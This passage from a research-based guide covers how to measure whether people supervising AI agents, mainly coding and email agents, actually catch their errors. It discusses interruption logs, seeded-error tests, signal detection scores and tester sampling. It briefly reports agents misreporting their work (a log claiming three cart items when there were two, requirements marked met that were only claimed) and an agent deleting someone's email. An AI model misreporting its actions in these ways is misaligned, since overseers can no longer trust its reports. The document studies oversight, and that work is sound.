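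Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the email agent does all day. Habits that people formed while supervising coding agents, whose work they can test and revert, may not suit supervising the email agent.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

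### Do experienced users monitor more actively?

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, a rise in both interruptions and auto-approval indicates active monitoring. Anthropic also acknowledges several other explanations, some of which could account for much of the rise.

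The product's default settings may be one reason experienced users interrupt more often. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so a new user who objected could refuse the request, while a user with auto-approve on had to interrupt. If people always interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each action and 21% when they didn't, an increase in auto-approve from 20% to 40% of turns would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. The 1% and 21% are invented, and Anthropic counts auto-approve by session, but the example reproduces the published rise without anyone becoming more watchful. To find out whether experience matters, a team would have to compare new and experienced users who have the same setting.

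The amount of work in a turn may also have grown. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that each prompt typically leads to about five agent actions for novices and about 12 for experts. Expertise here means how well someone seems to know the task, not how long they have used the product. But if new users resembled novices and long-time users resembled experts, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% would mean 0.75. The interruption rate would then have risen per turn but fallen per action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely people watch.

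Experienced users also differ from new ones. Anthropic's figures on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. That group excludes people who gave up on the agent after a bad week. The email agent's team can reduce this problem by following the same employees over time.

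Using Claude to label the data is less of a concern for the interruption rate, because software can record a stop without interpreting it. It is more of a concern for measures of why people interrupt, how involved humans are on the API, and whether Claude succeeded at tasks for Anthropic's staff, which Claude itself judged.

Anthropic's best-supported conclusion is that some people keep supervising after they turn on auto-approve, since anyone who interrupts an agent has at least looked at it. Its larger claim, that experience makes people better supervisors, has weak support because the study doesn't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

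The staff figures show why a team needs to measure outcomes as well as count interruptions and interventions. Anthropic treats both more interruptions by experienced users and fewer interventions by its staff as good signs. Both readings could be right, because the first comparison follows users as they gain experience and the second follows the product over several months. But the second reading is plausible only because the success rate also rose. Without that rise, the fall in staff interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 could equally mean that staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

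### What people do when they don't interrupt

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partly independent check on Anthropic's study. It uses almost 18,000 sessions collected from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so it mostly covers the same product with a different group of users. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the figure for new users in Anthropic's study.

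In another 45.7% of turns, the user waited for the agent to stop and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Interruptions therefore made up only about a tenth of the visible objections. The email agent's team would badly undercount objections if it counted stops and ignored replies such as "No, the other client".

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code people kept, and found that 59.4% ended up in the saved version of a project. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 55.9% where people and agents wrote it together. The researchers couldn't tell whether people kept more because the code was better or because they looked at it less.

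Less scrutiny is the more likely explanation, because an automatic security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything as in the shared ones. This isn't proof, since the developers and projects may also have differed between the two kinds of session. The email agent's team could make a similar comparison when employees start editing fewer drafts. The drafts have probably improved if recipients also send fewer corrections, but employees have probably stopped reading them if corrections increase.

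Abandonment is harder to measure, because people who give up may leave no record. A language model rated the success of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues captured at an average of 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that the average would be 65.9 if another 10% of all sessions had failed and gone unrecorded, and 51.2 if 30% had. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A rollout that reaches less experienced people could therefore raise the abandonment rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

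### Trust depends on the task

An average over all of an agent's actions also hides differences in what people want to control. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. After each task, the students rated it on several scales from 1 to 5. These are the averages for how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

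| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least in the email task, where their wish to approve its actions was by far the strongest. Pochampally and colleagues had designed the coursework check to have the highest stakes, yet students were fairly relaxed about it. In that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. In the email task the agent sent the message without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as the risk.

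The researchers use "delegation regret" to describe the discomfort of a user who accepts that the agent did the job well but wishes it had asked first. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused for a review. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

The study can't establish that irreversibility caused the difference. The email was also the only task that involved another person, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. OpenClaw sends emails without showing a preview, which would annoy people whatever they thought of agents in general. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so part of the lost trust may be a reaction to the agent's poorer performance.

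Pochampally and colleagues describe the students' trust as calibrated to each task, but they didn't compare the ratings with how often the agent was right. The study is evidence that people trusted some functions more than others, which Lee and See call specificity. It doesn't show whether the functions they trusted more were more reliable.

The study gives reason to expect that employees will resist letting the email agent send messages with auto-approve, even if most of its drafts are good. But employees who insist on approving emails may still approve them in two seconds without reading them.

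GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026) is a qualitative study of 13 users of such tools. GitLab, which sells a platform for coding agents, concluded that trust grows through many small experiences, such as an agent remembering a preference, and that one significant failure can undo weeks of that growth. The users wanted confirmation before critical changes, a way to reverse an action, and a record of what the agent had done and why. They were also frustrated when they had to give an agent the same instructions repeatedly.

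GitLab gives no counts, and 13 people are too few to show how common these reactions are, but the reactions do suggest what to look for in the logs. After a wrong deletion, the team can check whether the employee involved starts refusing more requests, and for how long. A monthly average over 200 people would hide that change. The team can also separate corrections that repeat an earlier instruction from new ones. If an employee tells the agent every Monday to sign off with her first name, the problem is the agent's memory.

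### Was anyone watching?

An overseer who doesn't interrupt an agent may be busy elsewhere, which could be common among people who run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on the use of Codex, its coding and work agent, in June 2026. Over one week, 28.6% of the company's own users ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

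At the 99th percentile, OpenAI employees had about 71 hours of agent work running per day, which is roughly three agents around the clock and more than anyone can watch as it happens. The study measures how much people delegate, not how they check the results. It does show that staff can supervise very differently from the public, so a low interruption rate among staff may not predict the rate at the next stage of a rollout.

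People who run one agent don't necessarily watch it either. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes an interface for following a coding agent's steps. Users interviewed for the paper said they didn't monitor the whole record. Some looked often, while others cared mainly about the final result. One liked being able to ask the agent about its current state without stopping it. If the email agent's team added this feature, interruptions might fall even if supervision stayed the same or improved.

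Fewer approvals can also reflect a preference about when to check. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The group wasn't especially confident, since 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. An employee who turns on auto-approve may be planning to check everything at the end of the day, so the team should look for that later check before concluding that she trusts the agent or has stopped caring.

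Some checking leaves no trace in an agent's logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. The model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed the answer, and as accepting if the user went on without visibly doing either. The records didn't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who verified an answer that way and found it correct would count as accepting. The data came from chatbots that answer questions, but the same limit applies to agents.

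The email agent's logs also record the same "yes" whether an employee looks up a contract before approving a reply or approves the reply without reading it. Only the response time differs. The team could log whether she opened the full draft, but she may open it without reading it. To measure attention, the team needs to seed drafts with errors and check whether employees catch them.

Biswas and Lin also found that visible checking was very uneven. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim, but among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the most checking had rates above 70%. If checking is as uneven among employees, a few careful people could produce most of the refusals in the email agent's log. An average refusal rate would then make other employees seem more attentive than they are, so the team should also look at how refusals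 are spread across employees.

### Can old logs predict reactions to a new version?

A correction in a log responds to what one version of an agent did. The next version may not make the same mistake, so the team can't simply replay the old messages to it. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tried to solve this by using a language model to infer from a recorded session what the user wanted and what would make them object. A simulated user then replied to new agents based on those inferences.

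Their score combines the agent's success with the user's effort. It is the share of goals the agent met multiplied by (*r* + 1)/(*s* + 1), where *r* is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and *s* is the number the simulated user sent. If a new agent meets 80% of the goals, and the simulated user sent seven messages where the real one sent four, the score is 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. The score is useful because it penalises an agent that gets good results only through constant correction.

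The simulated users were a limited substitute for real ones. Over 89 sessions, a language model rated their individual replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies. In about half of the replays, they asked for work that the real user never requested, which makes an agent seem more demanding than it is. They did respond differently to agents that avoided the original mistakes than to agents that repeated them. A team could use replays to find sessions worth examining, but it would still need real users to learn how often people interrupt the new version.

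### When the logs describe employees

Records of how people supervise an agent also show how fast they work, when they leave their desks and whom they write to. Published studies handle this privacy problem in different ways. Baumann and colleagues used sessions from developers who had opted in to logging in public projects. When Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety system, it used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study gave informed consent, could leave at any time and worked with invented documents.

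The email agent's 200 users are in a weaker position because they work with real mail and the organisation asking for their consent also pays them. An employer can link such records to personnel files. Johnston and colleagues did this for a small sample of employees, comparing their software's labels with the job titles on file to check whether it could identify developers from their requests. Their purpose was harmless, but a manager could link approval times to a performance review in much the same way.

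Fear of that use would also make the logs less reliable. An employee who thinks her manager can see her response times may leave each request open for thirty seconds before she clicks yes, which would raise her recorded decision time even though she read no more than before. She might also avoid undoing an action because that would leave a record that she approved a mistake.

The team should tell employees before the release which events it logs, who can see them and when it will delete them. The company should rule out using the logs to judge anyone's performance. For most signals, the team needs only the type of action, the time, the employee's answer and a code in place of their name. It can leave out the text of messages, which also protects clients who never agreed to take part. Someone outside the employees' line of management can keep the list that links codes to names.

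Codes alone don't protect people in small groups. If the legal department has three employees, everyone there may know who approved a particular deletion. The team can limit its reports to groups above a minimum size, as Anthropic did in its study. But this rule can hide rare events, and a single serious error may matter more in a rollout decision than thousands of routine approvals.

The team can deal with that by handling incidents separately from statistics. When an employee reports in the survey that she "found out too late" about an unwanted action, the form can include a follow-up question about whether a named reviewer may open the records of that incident. If she refuses, the team can still search for similar failures in test accounts without opening her mailbox.

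## Testing whether overseers catch an agent's errors

A team can test whether overseers check an agent's requests by seeding errors in some of them, because it then knows in advance which requests should be rejected. The team records which requests overseers reject, how long they take and how sure they are. Running the test is fairly easy, but choosing the errors and scoring the answers take more care.

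### Setting up the test

The team could take real requests from the past month and alter some of them. An altered request might address a reply to a different client with a similar name, move a meeting to the wrong week or propose deleting a thread that contains an unsigned contract. The rest of the screen should look as usual, or employees will learn to recognise the test items. The software also has to block all the altered actions so that approving one does no harm.

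An employee can only catch an error if they have access to the evidence against it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another model's restaurant recommendations. Each planted error broke one of the customer's requirements, such as a low price. A review that revealed the error was always on the screen, so missing information couldn't explain a failure to catch it.

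Chen and colleagues also asked for a reason with each decision, because an overseer that rejects nearly everything will catch errors by accident. In 98% of the catches, the overseer cited the requirement the recommendation had broken. The email agent's team can collect the same information with a one-line text box.

When people miss an error, the team needs to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a warning sign is accessible, whether the overseer notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. If the approval screen shortens every address to a first name, nobody can spot the wrong client and training won't help. Decision times can also help explain a miss. An employee who spent two minutes on an error before approving it may have looked and not recognised the problem.

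The seeded errors should include some without obvious symptoms. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it. Most of the email agent's mistakes would also be silent, since no error appears when, for example, a polite message goes to the wrong client.

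### Hit rates, false alarms and thresholds

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of harmful actions that overseers reject, or 1 minus the miss rate. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of harmless actions that they reject. The team needs both, because an overseer who rejects every action has a perfect hit rate but makes the agent useless.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each action gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks. Harmful actions look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, so she sets a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Her *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average harmful action and the average harmless one, as she sees them, in standard deviations:

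d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, and most spreadsheets can calculate it. An overseer who rejects 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. One who rejects 30% of each has a d′ of 0, because she is no more likely to reject a harmful action than a harmless one.

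The *criterion*, c, describes where she puts the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer with a positive c leans towards approving and needs strong evidence before she refuses, while one with a negative c leans towards refusing.

Chen and colleagues' results show why a team should look at both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its work. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed these claims were. But as the claims became more detailed, the false alarm rate of the most affected overseer rose from 58% to 96%. It ended up rejecting almost every correct recommendation, which its hit rate alone would not have shown. The overseers were language models, and the two most advanced ones barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show that people would react this way.

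d′ can't be calculated when someone catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. Chen and colleagues used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of actions. An employee who catches five out of five errors then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

### Two groups with the same approval rate

Suppose the email agent's team tests two groups of ten employees. Each person judges 50 actions, five of them harmful, so each group judges 500 actions, 50 of them harmful.

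| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 9 of 450 | 35 of 450 |
| Approval rate | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Hit rate (H) | 60% | 8% |
| False alarm rate (F) | 2% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.3 | about 0 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.9 | about 1.4 |

For group A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.30. For group B, z(0.08) is −1.41 and z(0.078) is −1.42, so d′ is 0.01.

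You can't tell from an approval rate whether overseers are paying attention. Both groups refused 39 actions, so their approval rates are identical. But group A refused mostly harmful actions, while group B refused harmful and harmless ones at the same rate, as it might have done by clicking at random.

The share of correct decisions isn't a much better measure. Group A judged 94.2% of the actions correctly and group B 83.8%. An employee who approved every action without reading it would score 90%, higher than group B, without catching a single error.

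Even group A let 20 of the 50 harmful actions through. If the real agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 times and people miss real errors as often as seeded ones, group A would let one through every 2,500 actions. Group B would let one through about every 1,090, hardly better than the one every 1,000 with no supervision. These rates are uncertain because they come from only 50 harmful actions per group. As with refusal rates, a single careful employee could have made all four of group B's catches.

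The criterion matters when the team decides what to do about missed errors. Suppose that group A hears about a message that went to the wrong client, and on the next test it rejects 40 harmful actions and 32 harmless ones. Its d′ is still about 2.3, but c has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. The employees have become more suspicious without getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. They catch ten more errors and reject 23 more harmless actions, which is worthwhile for messages to clients but probably not for calendar invitations.

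Warnings and extra confirmation clicks may have much the same effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested three ways to reduce overreliance on language models. All three reduced it in at least some versions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. If employees can't tell a sound deletion from a harmful one, the team should first improve what the approval screen shows them.

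### Deference or lack of knowledge

An employee may miss an agent's error because she knew the right answer but deferred to the agent, or because she wouldn't have known the right answer herself. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that separate these cases, which Ibrahim and colleagues include in their review of ways to measure reliance. For both measures, the person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again.

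*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. Neither measure counts cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

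The email agent's team could ask an employee to sort 200 messages into "keep" and "delete" before showing her what the agent proposes. If she is wrong and the agent right about 20 messages, and she accepts the agent's correction on 12, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she is right and the agent wrong about ten messages, and she keeps her own answer on seven, her relative self-reliance is 70%. If she kept her own answer on all ten but still caught few of the seeded errors, her problem would be a lack of knowledge. Showing her more of each thread might help, but telling her to trust the agent less would do little good.

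Deciding first makes people think about every message, which ordinary approval doesn't require, so the method works better for occasional studies with volunteers than for checking everyday supervision.

The team should also keep the two measures separate. Researchers often combine them into one score for "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people follow right advice or override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team that saw only the combined score might conclude that explanations had helped people catch errors.

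### What people missed in the Magentic-UI studies

In the seeded-error tests most like the email agent's situation, people check the finished work of a web-browsing agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

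In the first study, which had no planted errors, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and supervised it with the standard display, and the researchers checked the results. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

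In the failed pizza order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. An employee who reads the email agent's summary of a message without opening the message could make the same mistake.

The second study tested three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants saw completed tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows the process but leaves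 out the details that contained the errors.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each entry to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

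| Outcome | Standard display | New interface | Difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new interface, people found errors about 40 seconds faster but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed, because the interface sometimes showed one for a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet.

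The small gain in accuracy probably came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more wrong ones. The published percentages and averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new interface.

Twelve people are far too few to settle whether the new interface is better. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The interval for speed is consistent with no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence result is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and some of these may have come from the same people.

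The setting was also unusual. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely, so many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life. The researchers prepared the highlights and links by hand, and software might do this less well.

The studies give good evidence that experienced users of agents can miss consequential errors even while looking for them. The third study also gives a team that redesigns its approval screen a reason to test error detection separately. Employees may answer faster and feel surer without catching more errors, and the new screen would then look like a success in the logs and the survey.

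### Does taking part calibrate trust?

People might be better at judging an agent if they helped with its work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The four groups of about 60 people differed in whether they could edit the plan or had to accept it, and in whether they then approved or corrected each action or let the agent run.

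Three of the six original plans had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers scored the answer as calibrated if it matched the quality of the plan:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups, so editing plans did not improve calibration. With three sound plans and three faulty ones, a person who trusted every plan would also score 0.50, and most participants came close to doing that. These are the results for the group that could neither edit the plans nor control the actions:

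| Task | Plan rating | Calibrated trust in plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 10% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

This group distrusted about 14% of faulty plans (hits) and about 13% of sound plans (false alarms), so its d′ was close to 0, as in group B.

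Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised the agent's actions corrected it at least once. Yet in every group, at most 27% of people distrusted any particular faulty plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. The number of edits or corrections people make therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well they judge an agent.

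Users' involvement repaired some mistakes. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless someone split the step. Among users who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% ended up with a correct result. In the Japan trip task, supervising the agent's actions raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23%. But editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, correct outcomes fell from 95% to 75% among users who edited the plan and then let the agent run. Users who got involved also reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

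The way the researchers scored trust in plans has a weakness. They asked participants whether they expected a correct outcome, but compared the answers with the quality of the plan. The plan for the credit card bill was faulty but led to the right outcome 78% of the time, so trusting it was fairly sensible. The plan for the Japan trip was faultless, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and people who trusted the plan still counted as calibrated.

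He and colleagues also asked about trust after the agent had acted, and compared those answers with the actual results. Calibrated trust averaged between 0.64 and 0.66, and, as before, supervising the actions made no difference. This supports their conclusion better than the plan scores do. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation scored slightly lower on this measure (a correlation of −0.17). In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, by contrast, the more complacent participants detected more failures.

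The model is now old, and nobody could lose real money in the simulation. All three faulty plans were also in the tasks that people considered riskier, so the study can't separate the effect of a fault from that of risk. The study doesn't rule out that involvement can calibrate trust, but a team has no reason to assume that letting employees edit the email agent's plans will make their trust more accurate.

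### Real errors are rarer than seeded ones

Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and half of the original plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were faulty. In the example of groups A and B, one action in ten was harmful. A real agent might propose only one harmful action in 1,000, and people are likely to miss more errors when they are rare. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users said they checked an agent's work at first and stopped once it had done well for a while.

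The effect could be large. Suppose group A is just as able to recognise harmful actions during ordinary work, but weeks without an error raise its criterion from 0.9 to 1.4. Its hit rate would fall from 60% to about 40%. If the employees also stopped opening the drafts, d′ would fall too, lowering the hit rate further.

The team can reduce this problem by spreading the seeded errors thinly through normal work. If each of the 200 employees answers 20 requests a day, the team can place 50 errors among 50,000 requests, or one in 1,000, in about two and a half weeks. A concentrated test of 500 requests is much quicker, and it is useful for comparing two approval screens if both tests use the same share of errors. The team should treat the hit rate from a concentrated test as optimistic, and when it sets a minimum hit rate for a gate, it should specify how common the errors are in the test.

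Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because the team can only plant mistakes it has thought of. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Basing the seeded errors on the agent's past mistakes, including those that employees found too late, would make the test more realistic, but it still wouldn't cover failures that no one has noticed.

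### When people disagree about the right answer

Researchers can only seed an error in a task that has a right answer, and much of an agent's work doesn't have one. The aquarium in the Magentic-UI study charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed, and they wanted to use the average, highest or weekend price. In the recipe task, one of the same three saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. In the second study, the researchers realised partway through that "insufficient information to confirm" was a valid answer for several tasks, so they changed the scoring before analysing the results.

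The email agent's team can limit the test to errors that nearly everyone would reject, such as using a wrong recipient or date, or deleting a message the employee had marked to keep. Two people outside the team could judge every item independently, and the team would drop any item on which the two disagree. Employees should also be able to answer "I can't tell". Someone who gives that answer about a harmful action hasn't caught the error, but she hasn't approved the action either, and in real work she might have asked a colleague.

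These restrictions leave out tone, emphasis and tact, which may account for most of what employees change in a draft. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. A person has relied on the system too much if she used its help and didn't reach her goal, and too little if she went without it and failed where the system would have succeeded. They also suggest recording whether people check the output, for example by opening its sources. The email agent's team could record whether a client had to write back for clarification, and whether the employee opened the earlier messages before approving the reply.

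The outcome of a single decision is only a rough guide to whether the decision was good. A client may misunderstand a good email, and a careless approval may turn out well. These accidents matter less over several hundred messages, so the team can use outcomes to compare two versions of the agent or two stages of the release. The team still needs seeded errors to learn whether employees would stop a message to the wrong client.

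### Should employees know about the test?

People behave most naturally when they don't know they're being tested. But a secret test deceives employees about their own work, and those who discover it may stop believing what the company tells them about the agent. An employee could also act on a planted error as if it were real, for instance by warning colleagues that the agent nearly sent a contract to a competitor.

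In the Magentic-UI studies, participants signed consent forms, and in the two studies that showed them finished work, they knew their job was to judge whether it was correct. This avoids the deception but encourages people to check more carefully than usual. As a compromise, the email agent's team could tell volunteers that some requests over the next month will be tests, without saying which, and promise that no manager will see individual results. Knowing this will probably make them somewhat more careful, which is another reason to treat the measured hit rate as optimistic.

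The team must also decide when to reveal each seeded error. If it reveals the error as soon as the employee answers, she learns from the mistake, and her later answers partly measure the effect of training. If it waits until the end of the month, she may spend weeks believing that the agent chose the wrong client, and her trust ratings will fall because of an error the agent didn't make. Telling her at the end of the same day is a reasonable compromise. The team should then remove the seeded requests from the logs before calculating the agent's accuracy or the employees' approval rate. It should send the trust survey either before the test begins or after revealing all the errors.

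## Whom to ask, when, and how many

The 200 employees who use the email agent first differ from the 2,000 testers who come next, and the testers differ from ordinary subscribers. Asking more people doesn't remove these differences. If keen users rate the agent half a point too high, a survey of 2,000 keen users gives a precise score that is still half a point too high. The team needs to know how each group came to take part before it decides how many people to ask.

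### Who takes part at each stage

Employees already know the product and its engineers, so they will probably find the agent easier to use than outsiders would. Many also want the product to succeed, or think their manager does. Both effects raise their scores. Employees who have read the bug reports may give lower scores, because they know about faults that most users never encounter. The team should at least report the scores of the people who built the agent separately from everyone else's.

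How well people know the work matters too. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), first impressions of a system affected people's trust only if they had background knowledge of its subject. An employee who has dealt with a client for years can tell at once that a reply is wrong, but a new colleague may not notice, so the new colleague's high rating is weaker evidence that the replies are right.

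Invited testers are volunteers, who can differ from standard users. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) compared 77,028 installations of ESET's security software by beta testers, who try a product before its release, with 499,142 by standard users. The testers were almost three years younger on average, more often male and more often IT technicians. They rated their computer skills at 4.46 out of 6, compared with 4.18 for standard users. They also considered computers slightly safer from online attacks (4.10 compared with 3.90), which suggests slightly more trust in technology generally.

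These differences are small, and Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented ordinary users reasonably well. The main exception was geography. The United States accounted for 10.1% of standard installations but only 2.0% of testers' installations. ESET let anyone join and attracted tens of thousands of people. A company that picks 2,000 testers, or asks for people who are comfortable with agents, as Anthropic did for its browser agent, could end up with a much less typical group. Stavova and colleagues advise companies to choose testers more carefully when they have fewer of them.

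Even a modest difference in people's general trust in machines can affect how they rate a product. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people how much they trusted machines in general, then had them use an automated aid. After 40 trials, at the same level of reliability, people trusted the aid about 0.45 points more for each extra point of general trust on a 100-point scale. If testers score ten points higher than subscribers on general trust, the team can expect them to rate an identical agent four or five points higher.

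The best correction is to recruit people who didn't volunteer. The team could reserve 400 of the 2,000 places for randomly chosen subscribers, pay them for their time and compare their scores with the volunteers'. It can also reweight the answers to match the mix of jobs among subscribers. Suppose 60% of testers work in IT and rate their trust at 5.5, while the rest rate it at 4.5. The average is 5.1. If only 10% of subscribers work in IT, the reweighted average is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.6. Reweighting corrects only for traits the team has measured, so reweighting by job doesn't correct for volunteers being keener than other subscribers who do the same work.

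The last stage, 5% of subscribers, may not be a random sample, because the agent might reach only people who have updated their app. Users on the newest version may be early adopters or more active than most, according to *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022). The team should keep a list of everyone it selected, including people who never received or opened the agent, and draw its survey sample from that list.

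Frequent users can also be overrepresented. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically how heavy users can bias short A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. The paper proposes a correction based on resampling the data. Surveys have a similar problem. If half of the testers use the agent daily and half once a month, a pop-up survey that runs for one week reaches all the daily users but only about a quarter of the others, so about four in five people who see it are daily users. Inviting people by email from the full list of testers avoids this, although frequent users may still be more willing to answer.

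### People who leave and people who refuse

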